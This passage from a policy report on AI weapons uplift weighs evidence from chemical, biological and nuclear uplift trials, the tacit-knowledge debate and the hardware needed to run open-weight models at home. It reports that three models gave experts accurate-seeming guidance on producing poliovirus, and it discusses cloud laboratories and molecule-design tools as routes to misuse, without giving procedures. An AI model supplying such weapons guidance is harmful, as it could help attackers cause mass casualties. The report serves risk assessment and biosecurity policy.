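| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

More than half of the chemical plotters released something, but only about one release in 20 caused 100 or more casualties. Getting poison was evidently much easier than hurting a large number of people with it. But the database includes only discovered plots, and many plotters may never have wanted to hurt that many people.

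In chemistry, AI helps most with planning. Specialised software can suggest ways to make a given molecule, and the OPCW's advisers think it lowers the technical barrier to planning. Some of these tools are open-source and run on the user's own computer, so the difficulty of running a large general language model on a laptop may offer less protection in chemistry than the laptop argument assumes.

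The advisers also cite a well-known experiment in which a commercial drug-discovery model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The experiment is alarming, but an attacker would still have to do all the work of making and delivering one of these predicted poisons. Bajema and Zarka add that most attackers have little reason to look for new chemical agents because traditional ones already work well enough. They expect AI to bring "incremental gains, not a revolution", mainly for people who already know some chemistry.

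A bigger change could come from cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and automated equipment does the physical work. The OPCW's advisers cite a RAND count of 15 organisations that run them. Customers would not have to buy precursors or handle anything dangerous, so a government that watched only sales of chemicals and equipment would miss some of the activity. The laboratory's own checks on its customers would matter more. Bajema and Zarka say chemistry is currently less automated than biology because difficult reactions and safety requirements keep people involved.

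### Biological weapons

Living things multiply, so a biological attacker needs far less starting material. A contagious disease can also spread well beyond the people first exposed to it, so the worst case for a biological weapon is much worse than for a chemical one. A large and growing commercial industry supplies the equipment to hospitals, universities and start-ups. Transformer reports that in 2017 scientists rebuilt horsepox, a virus harmless to humans, from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. That is a lot of money for an individual, but a tiny fraction of the cost of an enrichment plant. Much of the remaining difficulty lay in skills that those scientists already had.

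This is why most assessments of AI risk concentrate on biology. If materials are fairly cheap and skill is scarce, a tool that supplies skill could matter a great deal. Models are also easier to test on biology, because developers can write questions about ordinary laboratory work without seeing state secrets.

Bajema and Zarka think this concentration has gone too far. They argue that the literature on biological risk focuses on people's capabilities and neglects their intentions. The experts they interviewed pointed out that attackers usually stick to methods they know. Someone who only wants to kill people can use conventional weapons, which are easier to get and to control. This is a fair reason to expect few attempts, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons than for most others, because a single success could do great harm.

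Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult of the 1990s, tried both biological and chemical weapons. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* reports that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, yet its biological attack in Tokyo harmed nobody. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people and severely injured 50, according to Transformer. The Soviet Union did produce biological weapons in quantity, but through a state programme that employed tens of thousands of people and ran for decades.

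Olvera concludes that money and qualified staff are not enough without experience of the particular work. A reader who had worked with DNA commented on her essay that the cult was a case of "freakish incompetence" that others might not repeat. The reader cited an American religious group whose 1984 biological attack in Oregon made about 750 people ill but killed nobody. The table's figures omit that attack, presumably because the database starts later. Two groups with opposite results are too few to show how hard this work is, and both acted before anyone could ask a language model for help.

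### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to pick up from written instructions. If biological work depends on it, then a model that can only write has limited value to a beginner. Brent and McKelvey argue that people should stop relying on this barrier. A University of Virginia blog post, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), sets out their reasoning, which has four steps:

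1. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that matters to a technical project and that people cannot easily put into words.
2. What biologists call tacit knowledge is really a collection of separate abilities, and someone can describe each of them in words.
3. A determined person without formal training can turn such descriptions into practical success.
4. Current AI models can supply the descriptions.

If all four are right, lack of laboratory experience no longer protects anyone.

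By definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone writes it down. So Brent and McKelvey can show that people have written down much of what they used to pass on in person, but this does not prove that no tacit knowledge remains. The dispute is about how much remains and whether a beginner can do without it.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for handling a pipette, a tool for moving small amounts of liquid. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that nobody has written down but that a colleague could explain. Communal knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. According to the paper, AI assistants will probably help with undocumented adjustments and with combining different fields, but will do little for muscle memory. On this view,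 words can capture a large part of tacit knowledge, but not all of it.

Some evidence suggests that models have learned the part of hands-on knowledge that can be put into words. For its August 2025 release, OpenAI used an unpublished multiple-choice test about practical problems that only people who had done the work were supposed to be able to solve. The test could not measure manual skill. Every model OpenAI tested, including its own open-weight ones, scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

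Opinions differ on how much muscle memory the work needs. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly. She reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get a basic liquid-handling task right, and that a single stray microbe can multiply and ruin a living culture. The reader who disagreed with her about Aum Shinrikyo thought this exaggerated, and wrote that basic coordination and first-year university knowledge are enough for most such tasks. Both are generalising from experience, and neither offers data on how long a beginner takes.

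Brent and McKelvey rely heavily on the case of Anders Breivik to argue that an untrained person can succeed by following written descriptions. Breivik, a Norwegian extremist, killed eight people with a home-made bomb in Oslo in 2011. He had no real scientific training, learned from the internet, and kept detailed notes on how he dealt with setbacks. Brent and McKelvey assert that what he did was more complex than the laboratory work of growing animal viruses.

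Breivik is a striking example, but he is only one man, and he was chosen because he succeeded. People who tried something similar and gave up rarely leave a record. His work was also chemistry, and critics who stress the difficulty of handling living material would not expect the lesson to apply to biology. The case is also limited as evidence about AI, because Breivik had no language model. If persistence and a search engine are enough, then tacit knowledge is a weak barrier, but a model also adds less to what a determined person could already do.

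Brent and McKelvey held long conversations with three models from 2024 to show that models can supply the descriptions. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus. One of the three was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that is free to download but too large for an ordinary laptop.

Nobody carried out the instructions, however, and the people asking the questions were not beginners. Brent is a molecular biologist who knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Novices in the 2026 laboratory trial used better models than these and got no clear benefit. That trial was too small to refute Brent and McKelvey, but it suggests that accurate answers to an expert's questions do not reliably show how much a model will help a novice.

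Other institutions have taken positions without adding much new evidence. Harvard's Belfer Center holds that language models can substitute for skills that once took decades of experience. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states more cautiously that general-purpose models provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge. The experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed were mostly skeptical that models can replace experience. Many of them remarked that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. They expected trained scientists without weapons experience to gain the most, because such scientists already have the hands-on skill and lack only specific knowledge.

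### What would settle it

Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks built around the abilities they think technical success depends on. Such tests would show more reliably whether models can give good guidance, but they would not show whether an untrained person can follow it.

A laboratory trial with harmless organisms could show whether beginners are held back by bad advice from AI models or by the limits of written instruction. Researchers would randomly assign beginners to get help from an AI model, an experienced biologist who could only send text messages, or the same biologist standing beside them. If the text-message group did about as well as the group taught in person, most of the skill can be taught in writing, and any remaining weakness in the AI group would come from bad advice. If the text-message group did much worse, practice and demonstration matter, and more knowledgeable models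 would not close the gap.

Researchers could also learn a lot from failures by recording whether the advice was wrong, the person misunderstood it, or the person understood correct advice but still could not carry it out. If the last kind of failure stayed common over several months of practice, the critics would have a strong case. If it faded after a few weeks, tacit knowledge would delay an attacker but not stop them.

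Robots could eventually make the dispute less important. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to replace much of this skill in time. Today's automated laboratories mostly need specialists to set them up for each new task, and Bajema and Zarka warn that automation itself requires new practical experience.

### How little is known about nuclear and chemical uplift

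Researchers have measured uplift almost entirely in biology. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants, none of which focused on chemical or nuclear weapons. Eight dealt only with biology, one mainly with biology, and one with a mixture of weapon types.

Question sets also cover the three types of weapon unevenly. Amazon (2026) tested its Nova 2.0 Lite model with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark that has no nuclear section despite its name. Advice from AI developers has also focused on biological weapons, according to VCDNP (2025), the Vienna centre that published Bajema and Zarka's study.

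Secrecy accounts for much of the gap in evidence about nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum points out that private companies cannot easily design realistic tests, or decide what score should worry them, without information that governments classify. This gap is less worrying because the main reassurance is the scarcity of fissile material, which would hold even if a model did very well on such a test. The gap in evidence about chemical weapons is more worrying. Obtaining precursors and producing the weapons are real obstacles, but they are less absolute than the lack of plutonium, and hardly any trials have measured how much a model helps people overcome them.

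Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists on all three weapons with about 150 questions, split by stage: research, acquiring materials and equipment, production, turning the product into a weapon, and delivery. This split is sensible because an attacker has to get through every stage and AI helps mostly with the early ones. The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". But only 17 to 34 people answered a typical chemical question, and many of their judgements predate the models of 2026. Bajema and Zarka recommend that researchers measure what existing models can do for each weapon type and then test new models often.

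Gupta and colleagues ran a trial in which 527 people with little or no relevant training, divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, wrote attack plans. Some used only a search engine, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on another day. Specialists marked the plans without knowing who had used AI. The nuclear scenario covered only the theft and smuggling of material, which the researchers regard as the main nuclear risk from people with so little training.

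The study defined "material uplift" in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the marking scale on at least one measure, found both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard. The biological plans showed the least sign of uplift, which is surprising given how much attention biology gets.

This is useful evidence that results for one weapon can't be assumed to apply to another, but weak evidence that biology is safe. Participants had a single six-hour session to write a plan. In Anthropic's trial, participants had up to two days, and those with Claude scored far higher than those without. The standard for uplift was also demanding, so a real but smaller effect would count as no uplift. Amazon was also assessing its own model.

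The experts' estimates are rough guesses. For biological plans written or revised with AI, technical experts put the average chance of successfully delivering the weapon at 7%, while terrorism and security experts put it at 25%. For chemical plans, the technical experts put the chances of delivering the weapon and of causing 100 casualties both at 11%, which implies that nearly every successful delivery would cause that many. In the historical record, about one chemical release in 20 did. The scenarios targeted large crowds, which would explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

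Some of the newest work on this subject consists of research plans. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, April 2026) sets out a research agenda for the US military that covers all of these weapons. For chemistry, the OPCW's advisers suggest that companies run "red-flag" tests before releasing a tool, to find out whether it could give serious help with a weapon, and check who uses the most advanced functions.

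Checks on users work only while a company controls access to its model. For example, Amazon responded to its radiological result by training the model further and updating the filter that screens its conversations. A repeat of the test then found no material uplift, but neither measure would be secure in an open-weight model.

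## What size of model a personal computer can run

The second premise, that a highly capable model does not fit on a personal computer, is the easiest of the four to check, because checking it is mostly arithmetic. Whether it holds depends a great deal on the computer. In late 2026, an ordinary laptop can hold a model of about 20 billion parameters, and a desktop costing close to $30,000 can hold the full version of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion). No single personal computer can hold Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) as Moonshot published it.

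The amount of memory in a computer determines which models fit. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the processor can read from that memory, limits how fast they generate text.

### How much memory a model needs

A computer stores each parameter in a certain number of bits, and eight bits make one byte. The memory a model needs is therefore:

memory in bytes = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + working memory

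Developers have usually released models at 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB, not counting working memory, and that is more than any gaming card has. At 4 bits it takes 16 GB. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 32 GB of memory for that card, the company's most powerful for gaming, so the 4-bit version fits with about 16 GB to spare.

The formula agrees with manufacturers' claims. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*, the DGX Spark, a small desktop with 128 GB of memory, supports models of up to 200 billion parameters at 4 bits. By the formula, a model of that size takes 100 GB, which leaves 28 GB for the operating system and working memory.

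Working memory holds the conversation so far. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps some intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them every time it writes another. A typical 32-billion-parameter model keeps about a quarter of a megabyte per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 English words) takes about 8 GB, and one of 60,000 tokens fills the space left on the gaming card. This is why Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, describes Qwen 3.8 27B, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as fitting in 32 GB only with a limited context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once).

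Newer designs need less working memory for long conversations. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a method called Kimi Delta Attention, according to the company's Hugging Face page for the model. The working memory of those layers stays the same size however long the conversation gets. This helps K3 handle a million tokens at once, but it doesn't shrink the model's parameters.

### Storing parameters in fewer bits

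Quantisation means storing each parameter in fewer bits. It is the main reason people can run useful models at home, because going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed for parameters by three-quarters.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes it less precise. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, while 4 bits can represent only 16. To use those 16 values well, the software divides the parameters into small groups and stores a scale for each group, so that the values are closely spaced for small numbers and widely spaced for large ones. It then rounds each parameter to the nearest available value.

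As bits are removed from each parameter, quality tends to fall slowly at first and then quickly, because each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between neighbouring values and therefore the typical rounding error. Each halving of the number of bits also saves less memory than the last. For a 32-billion-parameter model, going from 16 bits to 8 saves 32 GB, while going from 4 bits to 2 saves only 8 GB and leaves four possible values for each parameter.

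The scales also take up space, so a "4-bit" file is usually larger than the simple formula gives. K3's published file is about 1,560 GB, or nearly 4.5 bits per parameter. A popular 4-bit format for home use averages almost 5 bits, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 16 GB instead of 13.5 GB.

How much quality a model loses depends partly on when the rounding happens. Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit parameters from the first stage of its later training, so the model could adjust to the rounding as it learned. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Moonshot reports a score of 93.5 for K3, 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own figures and do not include a 16-bit K3 for comparison, but they show that a model with 4-bit parameters can score close to the best closed models.

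Most home users instead run models whose weights were rounded after training, and the evidence on these is more anecdotal. Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* describes tests by a hobbyist, TerminalBytes, who compared several compressed versions of Qwen 3.8 27B and its predecessor. Many run on machines with 32 GB of memory or less. A 1-bit version runs easily in 16 GB, "although with mixed results". One reader commented that the 4-bit version performs remarkably close to the original and fits on a 24 GB graphics card.

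Users are poor judges of a compressed model's quality, because small losses are hard to notice in ordinary conversation. These losses could matter more in specialised work, where one wrong number can spoil an answer, or in long tasks where later steps build on earlier ones. People who think the risk is low can reasonably argue that a compressed model may be less reliable than its published scores suggest. But rounding to 4 bits seems to reduce quality too little to support premise 2 by itself. Rounding to 1 or 2 bits reduces it much more, and people need those versions when a model is far too large for their machine.

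### What limits the speed

A model writes one token at a time. For every token, the processor has to read all the parameters that take part in the calculation, and on a home computer with a single user this reading generally takes longer than the arithmetic. That gives a simple upper limit:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Video Card Specifications* gives the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth as 1,792 GB a second. With a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the card has to read 16 GB for each token, so it can generate at most 112 tokens a second (1,792 ÷ 16), far faster than anyone can read. A DGX Spark has four times as much memory but, according to Kampman, a bandwidth of only 273 GB a second. It can run the same model at up to about 17 tokens a second, which is still fast enough for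 comfortable reading.

Actual speeds are lower, partly because the processor also has to read the working memory, which grows with the conversation. With 8 GB of working memory on top of 16 GB of parameters, the gaming card's ceiling falls from 112 tokens a second to about 75. Software also affects speed. A Hackaday reader who ran an older Qwen model on an Intel machine with 32 GB of shared memory found it about eight times slower than the Mac in the article.

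Some techniques get around the ceiling. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, so it can produce several tokens each time it reads its parameters. Data centres get a similar benefit by answering many customers at once. A home user can do the same with several questions, which produces more tokens in total but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

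### Why mixture-of-experts models save reading but not storage

The biggest open-weight models would be too slow to use if a computer had to read every parameter for every token. Their developers avoid this with a design called mixture of experts. Most of the model's parameters are in separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. In K3, the router selects 16 of the 896 experts in each layer. The name is a little misleading, since developers do not assign the experts to subjects such as biology or law.

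The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes about 335 GB to store, but the processor reads only about 18.5 GB per token. A computer with a memory bandwidth of 1,200 GB a second can therefore generate at most about 65 tokens a second. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the limit would be fewer than four tokens a second.

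K3 needs 1.56 terabytes of memory, even though it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or just under 4%, for each token. The router chooses experts again for every token and every layer, and over a paragraph it may use a large share of them, so the computer has to keep them all ready. The 104 billion parameters alone would take 52 GB at 4 bits, which would fit on a good laptop.

Few computer owners have anything like that. In a report covered by Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, suggests running K3 on 64 or more AI processors. The makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's top data-centre chips. Mozilla describes K3 as open but says most people who have it can't run it. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* reports that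 Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offered K3 only through the cloud.

### Reading parameters from a disk

Disk storage is much cheaper than memory, and a large disk can easily hold K3. Software can keep the parameters there and fetch them as the model needs them. Whether this is practical depends on the disk's speed.

Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* measured a sustained disk read speed of 11 GB a second, among the best results the reviewer had seen. The computer reads from memory more than 100 times faster. If it had to read all 52 GB of K3's active parameters from disk, each token would take nearly five seconds to generate.

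Good software can do better by keeping the parameters used for every token in memory and reading only the chosen experts from disk. K3's published dimensions imply that roughly half of its active parameters are used for every token. The computer would then read about 24 GB from disk for each token, which takes a little over two seconds. Keeping some frequently used experts in memory would shorten this further. Even so, a 300-token answer, about the length of this paragraph and the two before it, would take around ten minutes, and K3 always writes out its reasoning first, which adds more time.

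Developers can also design a model to keep some of its parameters on disk. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, reports that Qwen 3.8 Flash Next reads 51 billion of its parameters from storage. This can work well if each token needs only a tiny fraction of the stored parameters. If more developers do this, a computer's memory will become a less reliable guide to the size of model it can run. A disk remains a poor substitute for memory for models like R1 and K3, which need many gigabytes of parameters for each token.

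### Three tiers of machine

The table applies these limits to machines on sale in the United States. The figures for the larger machines leave a little over a fifth of the memory free, the same proportion as in Nvidia's claim for the DGX Spark. An ordinary laptop needs to leave a larger share for other programs.

| Machine | Memory | Price | Largest model at 4 bits | Open-weight models that fit |
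|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | about $1,300 | about 20 billion parameters | gpt-oss-20b |
| Gaming computer with an RTX 5090 | 32 GB on the card | from about $6,600 for the card alone | about 50 billion | Qwen 3.8 27B |
| Laptop or desktop with shared memory | 128 GB | about $3,500 to $7,900 | about 200 billion | gpt-oss-120b, or Qwen 3.8 27B at 16 bits |
| Mac Studio with shared memory | 256 GB | $11,299 | about 400 billion | Inkling-Small |
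| Mac Studio with shared memory | 512 GB | $29,799 with the largest disk | about 800 billion | full DeepSeek-R1 |

One example of an ordinary laptop is the 13-inch MacBook Air, which cost $1,299 after a price increase in June 2026, according to Engadget's *Apple hikes prices for most of its hardware*. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, suits a laptop with 16 GB of memory. It has 22 billion parameters by Epoch AI's count, so it takes up about 11 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The 1-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B is a newer alternative, but its results are mixed.

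Cheaper laptops often have only 8 GB of memory, which limits them to models of around 8 billion parameters. One such model is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is Alibaba's Qwen further trained on R1's outputs. People who say they run DeepSeek on a laptop usually mean a model of this kind. The 8B model has roughly one-eightieth as many parameters as the full R1, and we can learn little about either one by testing the other.

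A gaming computer is fast but has limited memory for running a model, because the graphics card has its own memory, separate from the rest of the computer's. Qwen 3.8 27B is among the strongest recent models that suit a 24 GB or 32 GB card. These cards have become very expensive. An RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 in August 2025, when Epoch AI estimated what one gaming card could run. By mid-November 2026, the cheapest one at a large American shop cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) found that German prices were starting to fall at the end of that month but still started at €7,176.

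Cards with 16 GB cost far less. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, from September, listed a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti at $761. 16 GB is enough for gpt-oss-20b but slightly too little for the usual 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B, unless the owner moves part of the model into the computer's slower main memory.

In machines with shared memory, the main and graphics processors use the same large pool, so most of it is available for a model. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) surveyed makers' American stores on 28 November. Machines with 128 GB started at $3,499.99 with AMD's Strix Halo chip and at $5,999.99 with Nvidia's RTX Spark, while a box with the chip used in the DGX Spark cost $7,901. The cheapest costs about half as much as an RTX 5090 and has four times the memory.

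A laptop can have the same amount of memory. Engadget's *Apple's new MacBook Pro tops out at $15K* (2026) lists the 16-inch MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip and 48 GB at $5,399. Upgrading to 128 GB adds $2,000, for a total of $7,399. The equivalent desktop costs $5,899. Apple's *Mac Studio* lists the desktop's memory bandwidth as up to 614 GB a second, more than twice that of a DGX Spark but about a third of the gaming card's.

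As Funk points out, large pools of fairly slow memory suit mixture-of-experts models much better than models that use all their parameters at once. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters, which take about 59 GB at 4 bits, but it uses only about 5 billion for each token. Its maximum speed on a DGX Spark is over 100 tokens a second, compared with about five for a model of the same size without experts. gpt-oss-120b is now more than a year old, and an owner might prefer the newer Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits in 128 GB of memory without quantisation.

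Computers with more memory can run a wider choice of models. The 4-bit version of Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, needs at least 180 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware, so it should fit in a Mac Studio with 256 GB. УНІАН's *Новий MacBook Pro шокував ціною* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the price of the top Mac Studio, with 512 GB of memory and a 16-terabyte disk, as $29,799. R1 would fit on a smaller disk, which would lower the price, since Apple charges $7,000 for a 16-terabyte disk in its laptops.

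### What this does to the second premise

The full R1, the model that made people worry about DeepSeek in early 2025, now fits on one desktop computer that Apple sells to the public. The model is still too big for nearly every other home computer. The Apple computer costs almost $30,000, which rules out most people but would not rule out a small group with some money or a determined person willing to borrow.

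For K3, the premise is much stronger. Digital Trends' *Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026) reports that several Mac Studios can pool their memory. Four with 512 GB each would have enough on paper to hold K3's published file, and at $29,799 each they would cost about $119,000. Storing K3 at 1 bit per parameter would shrink it to about 350 GB, which fits in one such machine, but it might then perform worse than a smaller model stored at 4 bits.

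Rising prices have strengthened the reassuring argument. Data centres are buying so much memory that less is left for everyone else. The DGX Spark cost $3,999 until February 2026, when Nvidia raised the price to $4,699, and by October it was $6,995, according to Funk. Engadget reported that a fully equipped MacBook Pro went from $7,349 in March to $10,149 at the end of June with no change to the hardware. These increases make it harder to buy a new machine but don't affect machines people already own, and it is uncertain how long prices will stay high.

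### Why long tasks strain a slow machine

Speed matters little for a short answer. At 10 tokens a second, a laptop writes 300 tokens in half a minute. But many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the user has to wait while they do. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, may write far more.

The next table shows how long it would take to generate different amounts of text. The token counts are invented but realistic. The first column uses the speed ceiling for a 32-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, and the last assumes that a computer fetches K3's chosen experts from a fast disk.

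| Task | Gaming card, 110 tokens a second | Ordinary laptop, 10 tokens a second | K3 from disk, 2.2 seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer (300 tokens) | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Long reasoning (20,000 tokens) | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 12 hours |
| Agent task (1 million tokens) | 2.5 hours | 28 hours | 25 days |

Agents also read a lot, including web pages, documents and the results of their own earlier steps. The computer can process many tokens of this input each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic speed matters more for this work than memory bandwidth. Shared-memory machines have often been slow at it. Tom's Guide's *Apple just announced the new Mac Studio with M5 Ultra* reports Apple's claim that the M5 Max processes prompts up to 3.9 times faster than the previous chip, the M4 Max. That would make the wait on long inputs much shorter, though "up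 to" means that many users will see a smaller gain.

Everything an agent reads and writes also takes up working memory. When Moonshot tested K3 on a web research benchmark, its software condensed the earlier material each time the text reached 300,000 tokens. A typical 32-billion-parameter model would need almost 80 GB of working memory for that much text, more than twice the total memory on an RTX 5090. A home user can condense the text sooner, but this loses more detail, some of which the agent may need.

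Slowness is a weaker obstacle than lack of memory, because a slow machine still finishes eventually. Someone who has spent months planning an attack would hardly be discouraged by waiting half an hour for a difficult answer, and could leave a laptop running overnight. Waiting 25 days for one agent task would be a much more serious problem, because agents often fail and have to start again.

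## Whether the end of Moore's Law keeps the limit in place

Slow hardware progress alone does not keep capable models off home computers, because developers have been cutting the number of parameters a model needs for a given test score much faster than memory has improved. People who hold the third premise, that hardware will not improve enough to put a highly capable model on a home computer, often point to the end of Moore's Law. They are partly right, since memory, the part of a computer that matters most for running a model, has improved slowly for years and recently became much more expensive.

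### What Moore's Law covers

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, with little increase in cost. Transistors are the tiny switches that a chip uses to calculate and store data. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. Moore's Law describes a trend in chip manufacturing, not a law of physics, and the trend has slowed. People also use the name loosely for faster processors, cheaper transistors, and cheaper or larger memory.

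Computers are still getting faster, at least for the kind of arithmetic that language models use. Until about 2004, manufacturers made processors faster mainly by raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. They could do this because smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so packing more of them onto a chip did not make it hotter. That stopped working around 2005, and manufacturers began putting more processing units side by side instead. This suits language models, whose arithmetic splits easily into parts that run at the same time. Epoch AI tracks the chips that companies use for AI, most of them in data centres. In its figures, which run to August 2025, the arithmetic speed of these chips was still growing by 36% a year, or doubling every 2.3 years.

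Transistors no longer reliably get cheaper. Some industry analysts predicted that each transistor would cost more on the 3-nanometre process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC than on the previous generation. AI chips have still become better value, because designers found ways to do more with each transistor, such as calculating with less precise numbers. Epoch AI estimated that leading AI chips became about 30% more cost-effective each year.

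Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that memory capacity and bandwidth in 47 AI chips each doubled about every four years. At that rate, memory grows less than sixfold in a decade, while arithmetic that doubles in speed every 2.3 years becomes about 20 times faster. The memory figures are not for home computers, but the most expensive MacBook Pro had the same 128 GB in 2026 as in 2024.

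For someone running a model at home, the slower trend, in memory, matters more, because capacity determines which models fit and bandwidth limits how fast they generate text. A laptop with a processor ten times as fast and the same memory would hold the same models and generate answers at nearly the same speed. People who cite the end of Moore's Law to argue that hardware will keep limiting home users would therefore have a stronger case if they cited the memory trend instead.

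### The memory shortage

DRAM is the memory used in personal computers, graphics cards and AI data centres. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, which cites the research firm Counterpoint, worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. The average price per unit of memory must therefore have been about 4.5 times what it was a year earlier.

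The steepest rise came early in 2026. In February, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) forecast in *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 90–95% in that quarter. In July, it forecast a further rise of 13–18% for the third quarter in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*. This rise was smaller partly because buyers in the PC and smartphone markets were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

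Data centres are the cause. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that three companies make roughly 90% of the world's DRAM and have been shifting production to high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use. It sells for about 30% more and takes up factory capacity that could have made ordinary memory. Engadget also cites a projection that AI data centres will consume about 70% of the world's DRAM this year. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped grows at least fourfold a year, so the industry makes a lot of fast memory, but very little of it goes into home computers.

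Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of SK Hynix, one of the three big memory manufacturers, forecast in July 2026 that the 2027 shortage would be the worst ever and that demand would exceed supply beyond 2030 (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*, Reuters). At an event in Indiana in August, he predicted that the memory boom would continue at least through 2030 (Lee, 2026, *SK hynix CEO Noh-Jung Kwak*). TweakTown, citing Reuters, reports that he saw "no clear signs" of the shortage easing.

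Kwak has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect one are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and drop in 2028. But TrendForce first forecast that prices would rise 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026, then raised its forecast to 90–95% after the quarter had begun. Nobody has shown much skill at predicting this market even a few months ahead, so a forecast for 2030 deserves little confidence in either direction.

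The shortage has already changed how much memory people's computers have. Mint's *PCs are getting less RAM for the first time* reports on a survey of computers whose owners chose to submit their details, in which average memory was lower than a year earlier for the first time. Over three months, the number of machines with 64 GB fell by 18%, while the number with 16 GB rose by 12.9%. The sample is not representative, but a separate survey of gamers showed a similar shift from 32 GB to 16 GB. For now, the third premise's forecast about hardware looks too optimistic, if anything.

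### How Xiao and colleagues measured density

Memory that barely grows will keep home models weak only if a given level of ability always takes the same number of parameters, and the number has been falling. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast. They define a model's "capability density" as a ratio:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has

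The reference models all come from one training recipe, so their density is 1 by definition. MiniCPM-3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, had a density of about 3, meaning it scored like a reference model with about 12 billion.

Training reference models of every size would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated the sizes in three steps:

1. They trained six small models, from 5 million to about 830 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They measured how badly each one predicted the correct answers to test questions, and fitted a formula to the results: error = a/N^α + b/D^β. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants that they chose to fit the data.
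2. Models this small mostly do no better than guessing on the tests themselves. The researchers therefore used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve, which converts prediction error into a test score.
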